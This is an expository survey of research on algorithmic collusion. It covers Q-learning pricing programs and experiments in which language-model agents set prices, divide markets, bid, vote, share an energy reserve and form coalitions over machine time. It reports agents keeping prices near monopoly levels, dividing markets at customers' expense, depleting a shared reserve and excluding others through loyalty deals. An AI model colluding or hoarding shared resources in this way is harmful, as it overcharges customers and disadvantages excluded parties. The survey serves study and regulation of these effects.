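Rival sellers share a pool of customers, so keeping a price high is a form of restraint, like limiting one's use of a shared processor. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to supply. If both charge 1.93, each earns 33.7 from every 100 potential customers. If one cuts its price to 1.66, it earns 41.2 and the other earns 20.1. If each firm charges the most profitable price given the other's, both charge about 1.47 and each earns 22.3. The critical discount factor for the high price is therefore (41.2 − 33.7)/(41.2 − 22.3), or about 0.4.

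Pricing is the best-studied case of algorithmic collusion, partly because researchers can calculate the competitive and monopoly prices and see where the algorithms' prices fall between them. Many firms also already use pricing software. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. Amazon lets sellers look up each other's current and past prices, so a rival can notice a price cut almost at once.

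### How Q-learning sets a price

Calvano and colleagues gave each of two firms a Q-learning program. The program keeps a table with one row for each pair of prices the two firms could have charged in the previous period and one column for each price its own firm could charge now. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the firm's total discounted profit if it charges that column's price after that row's pair of prices and chooses as well as possible afterwards.

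In every period, the program does the following:

1. It finds the row for last period's prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest value in that row, but sometimes picks a price at random.
3. It receives its profit and sees what the rival charged. The two new prices determine its next row.
4. It updates the cell it has just used and leaves all the others unchanged.

The update rule is

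new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × highest value in the next row).

The learning rate α is the weight given to the latest experience. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and a cell holds 500. The firm earns 34, and the highest value in the next row is 520. The latest experience is then worth 34 + 0.95 × 520 = 528, so the cell rises to about 504.

The Q-learning rule doesn't mention cooperation or punishment, and it uses the rival's last price only to help identify the row in the Q-table. A single Q-learner in a stable environment will find the best strategy if it explores enough, but this isn't guaranteed with two Q-learners, because each keeps changing the environment the other is learning about.

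The programs at first choose entirely at random, then do so less often over time. In the main experiment, they still chose at random about 14% of the time after 500,000 periods. They need this much training because they update only one cell at a time.

### High prices and a forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues let each pair of programs play until neither one's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods, and ran 1,000 such sessions for each combination of settings. They measured the profit gain, which is 0% if the firms earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn as much as a monopolist would. The average gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination of learning rate and exploration they tried. They then varied the market:

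| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms, one with a quarter of the other's unit cost | 71% |
| Two firms with 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | under 60% |
| Two firms with a δ of 0.35 | 16% |

The result for impatient firms is the table's best evidence that the programs respond to future consequences. When δ is 0.35, the threat of permanent competition is too weak to sustain the monopoly price, and most of the profit gain disappears. Rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available price could account for up to about 12 of the remaining 16 points. Programs without memory, which can't react to a price cut, also made only modest gains.

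In 28% of the main sessions, both firms ended up charging the same constant price. In the others, the firms charged different prices or cycled through several prices. Identical programs therefore settled on different arrangements, as groups of similar students did when they divided a series of budgets.

Calvano and colleagues wanted to find out why neither firm undercut the other, so they waited until prices had settled and then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response. If both firms had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price to about 1.54, however large the forced cut had been. Both programs then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases they returned to the original level within five to seven periods. The forced cut cost the firm that made it 3–4% of its discounted profit on average, and it was unprofitable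 in more than 95% of sessions.

After a small forced price cut, both programs then charged even less than the forced price before their prices recovered. Calvano and colleagues argue that this makes sense as punishment and would be unlikely in a system drifting mechanically back to its resting point. The programs never learned to punish permanently. They explored so much during training that permanent punishment would soon have trapped them in a price war.

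### Collusion or a failure to explore

Prices can also stay high because the programs have never discovered that undercutting would earn them more. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call this spurious collusion. They call high prices genuine collusion if rewards and punishments sustain them. Customers pay too much in both cases, but spurious colluders are not cooperating, because they are not holding back from a gain they have found. Copies of one model that exclude D and E out of shared habit likewise cause harm without cooperating.

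Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found high prices even among programs that had no memory or were designed to maximize only current profit. Future punishment can't deter either kind. To make the programs try different prices without random exploration, the researchers set their initial estimates of the profit from each price far too high. Whichever price a program tried earned less than estimated, so the program lowered that estimate and tried another price, until its estimates were realistic. It could stop at a high price without learning that a lower one would earn more.

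Calvano and colleagues compared two ways of exploring, inflated starting values and random exploration, in a market where the products were identical, cost 1 to supply and sold for at most 2. Programs without memory settled on prices well above cost with inflated starting values, but with random exploration they almost always settled on about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Programs with memory and a δ near zero also set high prices with inflated starting values and competitive prices with random exploration. Patient programs with memory that explored randomly earned more than 80% of monopoly profits and punished forced price cuts.

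*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains how learners can cooperate without any threat. Suppose two Q-learners without memory share the processor from the earlier examples. While both hold back, each learns that holding back earns 3. An occasional experiment with overloading earns 5, so one of them eventually switches, and the other soon follows. Both now overload the processor every week and earn 1, so their estimates of the value of overloading fall quickly. They rarely try holding back, so their estimates of its value still reflect the weeks when both did it. Both therefore return to holding back, and the cycle repeats.

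Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling, because the two learners' errors become linked even though they explore independently. The coupling disappears if the programs update the values of all actions at the same speed, for example because they can calculate what an untried action would have earned. It also depends on limited exploration. Abada and Lambin's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) similarly traces apparent collusion among programs that operate batteries to imperfect exploration, and shows that a regulator could improve the outcome by intervening while the programs learn.

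The 2023 comparison shows that a high price alone can't distinguish genuine from spurious collusion. It also gives good reason to think the 2020 programs weren't merely failing to explore, since they priced almost competitively when they had no memory or little patience. But it relies on the forced price cut as evidence of punishment, and researchers have since disputed what that test shows.

### Whether the punishment deters anything

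In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in a close copy of the 2020 market and then stopped their learning. On average, prices settled about two-thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When one program was forced to cut its price, its rival lowered its price too in 1,013 pairs, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 92% of them. The original finding therefore holds up well.

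They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its own price, much as it did when the first program cut its price. Epivent and Lambin had already found this in the same market. The result proves little by itself because, as Calvano and colleagues pointed out in 2023, many trigger strategies punish any departure from the agreed price. But they were still puzzled that programs learning by trial and error would do so.

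The return to high prices is also weaker evidence than it seems. In 914 of the pairs, the two tables led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every one of the 225 possible starting points. Such a pair will return to those prices after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 92% of their sessions and took it as a sign that the programs could reliably restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that even pairs with random tables returned 70% of the time, compared with 99% for trained pairs. Training made the return faster and usually led to a high price, but neither effect shows that the programs had learned to deter price cuts.

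Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's most serious objection is that the forced price cut lasts only one period, after which the program goes back to its old table. A firm trying to exploit its rival could instead anticipate each response and keep adjusting its price. They calculated the best such plan against each trained program and found that it would raise discounted profit by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one firm had a profitable plan of this kind.

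This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper, in which Calvano and colleagues concluded that even a clever opponent would have very little scope for exploiting the trained programs. They found that about half of the main sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium and that the programs lost only 0.2% of profit on average by not choosing the best price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the 0.2% figure measures the gain from changing one price and then following the old table again. The 2020 paper describes solving a system of linear equations, which fits that reading because finding the best complete plan isn't a linear problem. If they are right, a firm could gain a lot from a better plan even when it would gain almost nothing from changing a single price.

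Differences in training don't seem to explain the whole gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained five pairs until their strategies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, and the best plan still gained 10.4% on average. But five pairs is a small sample. All of these results also concern programs that store a value for every situation in a table, so they may not carry over to programs based on neural networks.

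If the audit is right, the threat of a price war deters the simplest deviation but not the most profitable one. High prices last because the programs stopped exploring before they found that deviation, but a more capable rival might find it. In simulations reported in *Collusion by mistake*, by Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, some more sophisticated algorithms exploited ones that only seemed to collude, so better software could sometimes make markets more competitive. It could also learn punishments that deter even the most profitable deviation. Calvano and colleagues cite work by Frick in which more advanced algorithms learned genuine collusion much faster than Q-learning does.

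Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the original experiment. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains theoretically how Q-learners can get locked into high prices, and classifies one form of this lock-in as spurious. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) continues to treat the trained programs as following an implicit system of punishments, and proposes to prevent collusion by detecting and dismantling that system. This remedy would achieve less if something other than the punishments keeps prices high.

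### New partners and slow learning

Coordination also depends heavily on which programs trained together. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different sessions, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. Because the programs could still learn, most of the gain came back in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso re-matched programs that could no longer learn. Prices had been 67% of the way to the monopoly level and fell to 13%, where they stayed. An operator could therefore disrupt this kind of collusion by changing which agents meet, but if the agents keep learning, it would have to keep re-matching them.

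With mid-range settings, the 2020 programs needed about 850,000 periods of training on average, or about eight years if firms changed their prices every five minutes. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's goals. They also object that the experiments commit competitors to the same algorithm.

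Calvano and colleagues reply to the first objection that prices start to rise long before training is complete, and that firms can train their programs in simulation before using them. Training in simulation would help only to a limited extent, given the results with new partners, because a program trained against a simulated rival still has to learn to coordinate with the real one. Faster algorithms would weaken the objection more.

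### Which outcomes learning can reach

Learning theory allows for collusion but doesn't predict it. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues extend their finding about Q-learners that start close to an equilibrium to several methods that adjust a strategy gradually instead of storing values in a table. Competitive and collusive prices can therefore both be stable under many kinds of learning, and which one agents reach depends heavily on where they start. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) examines how exploration affects which of the sustainable outcomes agents reach, and how this effect depends on the length of their memory.

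Firms can also choose how their programs learn. Compte considers Q-learners that add a fixed bonus to the value of some actions, such as high prices, before choosing. If the bonus is very large, a rival's ordinary program would eventually learn that undercutting is profitable. A moderate bonus can benefit the firm that uses it, because periods in which both programs are stuck competing become rarer and shorter.

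Compte looks for pairs of bonuses that neither firm would want to change, and finds that they can make collusion much more common. The bonuses increase collusion most when random shocks hit each firm's profits separately, because it is then especially hard for ordinary Q-learners to return to cooperation together. A firm could adopt a bonus without intending to collude, simply by testing two versions of its software and keeping the more profitable one. An outsider might find the bonus hard to detect.

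### Petrol stations and rents

Economists who study real markets can see prices but rarely the software that sets them. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no record of which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. In local markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all the stations had adopted the software.

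If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, a station that adopted it alone should have benefited too. The pattern suggests that the algorithms weakened competition with each other. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites the study as evidence of algorithmic collusion, but Calvano and colleagues caution that field studies of this kind, including one of Amazon, typically can't identify what keeps prices high. The stations' programs might punish price cuts, follow fixed rules for responding to competitors, or have stopped exploring before learning that price cuts are profitable.

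Longer price records wouldn't necessarily help distinguish the three explanations, which differ mainly in what would happen after price cuts that nobody makes. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that market data show only how one group of algorithms actually behaves. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues suggested that competition authorities could obtain a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulated market, which they could never do with a human manager.

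In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and several states sued RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage non-public data about their rents and leases, and that the software used these data to recommend rents to all of them. An algorithm can raise rents in this way without learning to punish price cuts.

In November 2025, the Department of Justice announced a proposed settlement, which needed a court's approval. It would stop the software from using competitors' non-public data when it recommends rents, and would require any such data used for training to be at least 12 months old. A settlement doesn't decide whether the conduct was illegal. The case also doesn't test Harrington's argument that software that learns to collude on its own doesn't violate the main American antitrust statute, because the alleged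 wrongdoing includes landlords sharing data.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable field study of language-model agents that divide resources or vote. The evidence about such agents comes from experiments.

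## Experiments with language-model agents that share resources or vote

The Q-learning programs that set prices needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn a strategy. A language model can read the rules of a game in plain English and start playing, so whether it holds back depends mostly on its earlier training and its instructions. Piatti and colleagues tested this in 2024 with GovSim, a simulation in which groups of language-model agents share a renewable resource. Most groups failed to preserve the resource. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues build on that result by asking how scarce a resource must be before agents begin to exhaust it.

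### A reserve that regrows

In their simulation, four copies of one model each manage a household's electricity. Every household has 7.25 kWh to spare by day and needs 10 kWh at night, so together they are short of 11 kWh. They can draw this from a shared reserve that holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full. Each day it regrows by

r × S × (1 − S/K),

where S is the energy in the reserve, K is its capacity and r sets the speed of regrowth. With r = 0.611, a half-full reserve regrows by 9.17 kWh, which is the most it can manage. At 10 kWh it regrows by only about 5, and an empty reserve doesn't regrow at all. Taking too much today therefore also reduces what comes back tomorrow.

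Each agent's instructions were to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasted. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce future supply for everyone, but no request to preserve the reserve. Agents could switch off some of their own demand or contribute spare energy. They couldn't communicate, and they could see the level of the reserve but not how much each of the others took. They didn't know that each run lasted 24 rounds.

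Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied the speed of regrowth and ran each model ten times at each speed. The percentages below show how far the reserve was below its most productive level, averaged over each run:

| Highest possible regrowth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
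| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

The agents preserved the reserve only when it could regrow fast enough to meet their full demand. In the slowest condition, they practically emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20. The households then had to buy energy from the grid, and more than 93% of these purchases came in the second half of the run. Not counting wear on the reserve, the agents could have kept it half full if each had used about 0.46 kWh less per night, under 5% of what it needed.

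Grok's overuse of the reserve is not quite a failure of cooperation, because patient agents would have had reason to hold back even without any threat from the others. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what selfish agents would do if each followed a fixed rule and never punished anyone. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, such agents preserve the reserve at all four speeds, because each will need it later. At 0.90, they let it fall 35.6% and 58.2% below its most productive level in the two scarce conditions, almost exactly as Grok did.

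The models behaved as if they were impatient, but they may simply have planned badly or misunderstood how the reserve regrows. Asking them to reason at greater length reduced Gemini's shortfall from 45.5% to 10.2% in the slowest condition, but didn't help GPT or Grok. The calculation is also approximate and assumes a game with no end. Because the agents couldn't see who had taken too much, the experiment provides little evidence about whether they would punish someone who did.

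### Bidding for a fixed capacity

The Kelly mechanism divides a fixed capacity in proportion to what agents bid, and each agent pays its bid. Suppose the whole capacity is worth 2 to each of two agents. If both bid 0.5, each gets half, worth 1, and has 0.5 left after paying. Neither can do better by changing only its own bid, so this is the competitive benchmark. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but has 0.9 left.

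An agent can gain in the short term by abandoning the low bids. If it raises its bid to about 0.35 while the other stays at 0.1, it has about 1.2 left for that round. If it expects competitive bidding in every later round as a result, it has reason to keep its bid low only if its discount factor δ is at least slightly above 0.4. The agents' savings come at the expense of whoever collects the bids, who gets 0.2 instead of 1, so low bids may amount to collusion if that lost revenue matters.

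Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Gemini Pro play this game. Agents told to maximise their profit for the current round converged on the competitive bids. Agents told to maximise their total profit over several rounds didn't reliably cooperate. They changed their actions very slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started.

Yao and colleagues show three ten-round trials in which two agents settled on low bids after being told how. The researchers explained in the prompt that both agents would gain by lowering their bids together, and advised them to signal with a low bid, match a low bid from the other agent and punish a high one. The trials therefore show that the model can carry out a trigger strategy described to it, but not that it would find one itself.

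Yao and colleagues also tested whether agents punish a partner for overproducing, in a game where two agents choose how much to produce and each agent's output lowers the price for both. The agents started at the competitive output of 5 and reduced it step by step to 3.75, the best level for the two together. The experimenters then forced one agent up to 5.625. The other went back to 5, and returned to 3.75 after its partner cut production. Near the announced end of the game, an agent raised its output again, as theory predicts when few rounds remain.

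In larger groups, the agents cooperated if they could see each other's actions but behaved erratically if they saw only the total. The firms in Green and Porter's model collude by watching only the market price, which suggests that the total could have been enough. Yao and colleagues think the agents' choices depend on whether the others act fairly, which a total doesn't show. If so, publishing only combined figures might disrupt cooperation among language models more than among those firms.

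### Repetition compared with commitment

Repeated play gives agents a reason to cooperate but leaves them free to stop. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared repeated play with other ways of supporting cooperation, some of which bind the agents. They tested six models on four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player game about contributing to a common pot. They told each model to maximise its own points and had it play with all the others.

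In repeated play, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and agents could see the previous three rounds. In two other versions, agents changed partners every round. In one, they saw the new partner's recent record, and in the other, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.

Two other mechanisms use binding commitments. Agents can hand their decision to a mediator whose plan is public. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator might cooperate on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and defect on behalf of one that delegates alone. Agents can also sign contracts that attach payments to actions. Suppose cooperation pays 2 each, a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0, and mutual defection pays 1 each. If a lone defector must pay its partner 2, each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The agents proposed the mediators and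 contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

The scores run from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | Binding commitment? | Average score | Score after weaker models lose ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | No | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their records | No | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| New partners, with longer chains of records | No | 0.23 | Not calculated |
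| Mediator | Yes | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | Yes | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common, as they might if users switched to better-performing agents. In that simulation, repetition works almost as well as binding commitments, so much of its lower average score seems to come from mixing models that play well with models that don't. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, did worst overall. But each combination of models ran only three times, so small differences between mechanisms or models may not be meaningful.

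Changing partners removed just over half of the benefit of repetition, even though agents could see their new partners' records. Showing agents more of the history reduced the benefit further. One reason may be that a record of defection is ambiguous, since the agent may have been punishing someone who deserved it.

The models also punished defection much more reliably than they rewarded cooperation. When partners changed, the models defected 80–100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the last round, but they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. An agent in such a population has little reason to build a good reputation. An operator that wants to break up a coalition could therefore try moving agents between groups, as in the re-matching of pricing programs, but this would probably also weaken arrangements that benefit everyone.

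In theory, repetition, contracts, mediators and longer chains of records can all support cooperation, but universal defection remains an equilibrium under each. Theory therefore doesn't predict the differences in the table, which depend on what the models work out and agree on.

Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma also hardly changed when Tewolde and colleagues set the chance of another round at 70%, 80% or 90%. The critical discount factor for their payoffs is 0.5, so cooperation was sustainable at all three levels. Still, unlike these models, experienced people cooperate more as the chance of another round rises.

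### Whether agents react to each other

The threat of punishment can sustain cooperation only if agents respond to what their partners do. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Five models played against copies of themselves, and all knew which round was the last.

Han and colleagues separated the effect of an agent's own last move from that of its partner's. Write p(C,D) for the chance that an agent cooperates after it cooperated and its partner defected, and likewise for the other three combinations. Then

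persistence = ½[p(C,C) + p(C,D) − p(D,C) − p(D,D)]

reciprocity = ½[p(C,C) + p(D,C) − p(C,D) − p(D,D)].

A tit-for-tat agent scores 1 on reciprocity and 0 on persistence because its choice depends only on its partner's last move. An agent that permanently punishes defection cooperates only after mutual cooperation, so it scores ½ on both.

Persistence was larger than reciprocity in all five models, though only slightly for Claude Haiku 4.5. Reciprocity was positive in four models and negative in Qwen3 235B, so Qwen3 235B was more likely to cooperate after its partner had defected.

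This makes tit-for-tat a poor description of how these models play, but it doesn't rule out deterrence. Persistence can even make a weak punishment more effective by making it last. In Han and colleagues' game, the payoffs are penalties, and defecting against a cooperative partner saves 2 points. If the partner then defects, an agent that has gone back to cooperating loses 8 points. Suppose, hypothetically, that one defection lowers the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by 10 percentage points. If the effect ends there, the defector loses only 0.8 points on average. If 70% of the effect carries over from each round to the next, the defector loses about 2.7 points on average over a long game, which is more than the 2 points it saved.

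The measured persistence may also partly reflect differences between agents. Han and colleagues told half of the agents that they were cooperative and half that they were selfish. If one half always cooperated and the other always defected, the combined data would show a persistence of 1 even if no agent considered its own last move. Qwen came fairly close to such a split, but with the roles reversed. When told it was selfish, it cooperated more often by 68 percentage points at most payoff levels and by 91 at the lowest.

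The known last round is another reason to interpret the result cautiously. The threat of punishment can explain cooperation in such a game only if the models reason less far ahead than theory assumes or doubt that their partners are fully rational. Games that end at random, like those in CoopEval, better test whether punishment sustains cooperation.

Han and colleagues' main experiment provides stronger evidence that patience and punishment alone don't explain these models' choices. They multiplied all the penalties by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. The number cancels out of the critical discount factor, (d − c)/(d − p), leaving it unchanged. Yet Grok 4.20's cooperation rate varied between 27% and 91%, and the other four models' rates also changed, though less. A model that cooperates in one test might therefore stop cooperating if only the units change, for example from hours of computing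 time to seconds.

### Coding agents that keep earlier promises

Simple games may miss how agents behave when sharing is only part of their work. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents separate programming tasks and one shared machine for running code. Each agent had to reconstruct a program from its documentation and a copy it could run but not read, usually within 25 minutes. An agent could make almost no progress without time on the machine.

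Before each round of access, every agent requested a place in the queue and a length of access, stated how many of its 1,000 credits it would bid, and gave its reasons. Agents could also message each other privately. Each agent then cast a ballot ranking the whole queue, and a scheduler used the ballots to set the order. The instructions made bids the main basis for the ranking.

Agents nevertheless made deals that outlasted the round. Some gave up a good place in return for a better one later, when they would need it more, and their partners kept the agreement. One agent explained that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Pairs agreed to alternate for the rest of a task, much like bidders in a cartel taking turns to win. Agents also created general rules. One proposed breaking ties by task number, and another later applied this as an established convention.

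Kumar and colleagues used language models to classify the negotiations. Four of the eight models they tested regularly formed such relationships. These are the shares of rounds in which each behavior appeared:

| Behavior | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading favours across rounds | 19% | 13% | 18% | 21% |
| Forming a coalition | 14% | 10% | 27% | 16% |
| Passing up a better option out of loyalty | 11% | 1% | 6% | 9% |
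| Favouring a partner over an agent with a similar claim | 2% | 3% | none | 6% |

The other four models, which were older or cheaper, did almost none of this and mostly relied on standard scheduling rules, such as running the shortest job first. Kumar and colleagues did not test mixed groups, but if both kinds of model shared a machine, agents that form coalitions might push the others to the back of the queue.

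Favours, coalitions, loyalty and concern for reputation all disappeared when GLM-5.3 had no memory of earlier rounds, as one would expect if they depend on past dealings. This suggests that wiping records could prevent exclusion, but it would also prevent agents from repaying a concession to someone with an urgent job.

A larger starting budget gave an agent only a temporary advantage. One GLM-5.3 agent that started with 500 extra credits got first place in 45% of rounds while it had more than two-thirds of its budget left. Once it had less than a third left, its share of first places fell to 11%, below the 20% it would get by chance.

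It is less clear why agents kept their word. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether agents would punish a partner that broke a deal. Some of the relationships also gave way to bidding wars late in a run. The reports agents wrote between tasks may have contributed by encouraging them to drop any strategy that hadn't led to a finished program.

Loyalty also sometimes required little sacrifice. One agent kept a promise in its ballot while noting that the combined ballots would probably give it the place it wanted anyway. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *M3-BENCH* that cooperative behavior in language models can go together with opportunistic reasoning. A kept promise is therefore weak evidence that an agent would keep one that required a large sacrifice.

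Kumar and colleagues also did not establish whether these arrangements helped the agents finish more work as a group. A coalition could save time by settling disputes quickly, or waste it by giving the machine to an agent that needed it less.

### Voting on a single offer

SCARCE's agents voted repeatedly on the order of a queue, and no agent had the sole right to propose. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) studied a setting closer to the Monday meeting. Each of three agents represented a group and was told to get the best payoff for it. After the agents exchanged proposals, one of them chose a plan from a fixed list, and all three voted on it. If the plan did not pass, every group received a fallback payoff.

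GPT-4.1 played 12 such games in which the groups' interests conflicted. Each list contained exactly one plan that would leave all three groups better off than the fallback. Ali ran every game twice under each voting rule, with different information about the earlier messages each time. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each left one group worse off. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone.

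The result under majority rule resembles the minimum winning coalitions that theory predicts and human committees often form. The unanimity rule protected the third group but rarely produced a deal. Proposers put the plan that would have benefited everyone to a vote in only two of the 24 cases, so the voters weren't the main obstacle.

Ali then tested whether better information would help proposers, using another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and the unanimity rule. In one game, the agents could choose among these payoffs:

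| Plan | Proposer | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested by the second agent | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered by the proposer | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The second agent vetoed the offer because it would have lost nine points. The proposer got 41 points instead of the 57 it could have had from the other compromise. Under majority rule, the same votes would have passed the offer, so the proposer's mistake was to ignore the second agent's veto.

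The final experiment used 60 games of this kind. Ali gave two copies of the proposer the same payoffs, the same request from the agent at risk and the same reminder that all three had to agree. One copy also saw how many groups would gain from each plan. That copy reached agreements that benefited everyone in 31 of the 60 games, compared with 6 for the other copy. The voters never saw these counts. They approved every offer that helped all three groups, and the agent that stood to lose vetoed every other offer.

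Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so choosing at random would have picked one of them half the time. Without the counts, proposers did much worse than that. In 54 of 60 games they chose the plan that was best for themselves, and it was vetoed. With the counts, they did about as well as random choice. Always holding a vote on the requested plan would have offered everyone a gain in all 60 games. A company that uses a unanimity rule could therefore get better results by guaranteeing a vote on the plan requested by the agent most at risk, although Ali did not test this.

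Ali's voting experiment does not test lasting coalitions, because each game ended after a single final offer. The two agents that gained under majority rule could not promise each other future support, and the third could not retaliate or offer a bribe later. Proposers also could not learn from a veto. In Agranov and colleagues' experiment with people, by contrast, proposers who kept the role usually chose the same partner for each new budget.

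The most direct test would be to give language-model agents a new budget every round, pick proposers by lottery and decide by majority vote. If the same agents kept getting nothing, the experimenters could have one of them offer a coalition member a large bribe. They could then compare the member's answer with that of an agent that gets the same offer but has no memory of the coalition. If only the agent with a memory refused, this would suggest that the coalition's history holds it together. Neither SCARCE nor Ali's experiments make this comparison, so they don't show whether language-model agents would keep a trio like A, B and C together when one member could gain by leaving.

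## Experiments in which language-model agents collude at others' expense

Collusion among language-model agents is better studied in markets, where sellers' restraint raises prices for customers who have no vote.

### High prices within 300 periods

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 in the two-firm market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning programs. The competitive price there is about 1.47, and a monopolist would charge 1.93. In each period, each agent received both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods. It also wrote plans and insights to read in the next period. It wasn't told how demand depended on price, or that its rival was also a program. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, retaliation or price wars.

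Fish and colleagues compared two versions of these instructions, with 21 runs of 300 periods each. One version repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and said that a firm usually sells more if it charges less than its competitor. Prices rose above the competitive level under both. The firms earned close to the monopoly profit under the profitability version. Under the version that encouraged experiments, the average price was 1.69 and profits were a little over halfway from the competitive to the monopoly level. By comparison, the Q-learning programs had needed about 850,000 periods of training to reach stable high prices.

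Concern about price wars seems to have contributed to the high prices. Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of the runs, erased an agent's insights and replaced its plan with a sentence warning against price wars. The agent then set a price 0.039 higher on average than it had originally. When the replacement sentence was about undercutting the competitor, the price fell by 0.038. Both effects are small compared with the monopoly markup of 0.93. They go in opposite directions, so erasing the insights can't explain both.

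Agents also tended to lower their prices after a rival did, which Fish and colleagues consider consistent with rewards and punishments. But the response was weak. Under the first version of the instructions, an agent lowered its price by only about 0.01 in the period after a rival cut its price by 0.10, and about half of the effect carried over from each period to the next. If a large cut had the same effect, a firm that dropped from 1.93 to 1.66 for one period would gain 7.5 per 100 potential customers at once and lose only about 2.6 afterwards. A deliberate cut might provoke a sharper response than the ordinary fluctuations behind these figures. If it would not, the agents were avoiding a price war that their rivals were unlikely to start.

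### Dividing a market

Firms can also avoid competing by dividing markets between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had agents run two firms and choose how much to produce of two goods. In the main version, each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50, with the costs reversed for its rival. The price of each good was 100 minus half its total output. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know that the game would last 50 rounds.

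If both firms compete in both markets, each good sells for about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only the good it can produce more cheaply and acts as a monopolist, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. A firm could earn another 200 by returning to the market it had left. But if it expected its return to bring back competition in every later round, it would do better to stay out at any discount factor (δ) above about 0.36.

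Many of the six models that Lin and colleagues tested divided the markets, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt customers. In one run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the markets completely, and customers' gains from trade fell to about 73% of the competitive level, close to the 67% they would get under two full monopolies.

Lin and colleagues report that agents never returned to a market once they had left it, and infer that the agents expected retaliation. But because no agent returned, there was no retaliation to observe. The agents may have just stopped considering the other good, much as Q-learning programs can stop exploring before they discover that undercutting is profitable. GPT-4.1 agents also divided the markets when the two costs were 49 and 50, so a large cost advantage wasn't necessary.

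Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, studied auctions in which buyers and sellers both post offers and trade when the offers meet. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other. Regulatory oversight could curb this, but sellers who were also under urgent pressure could continue to coordinate prices despite the oversight. The auctions were short and involved only GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

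### Which models raise prices and which ones profit

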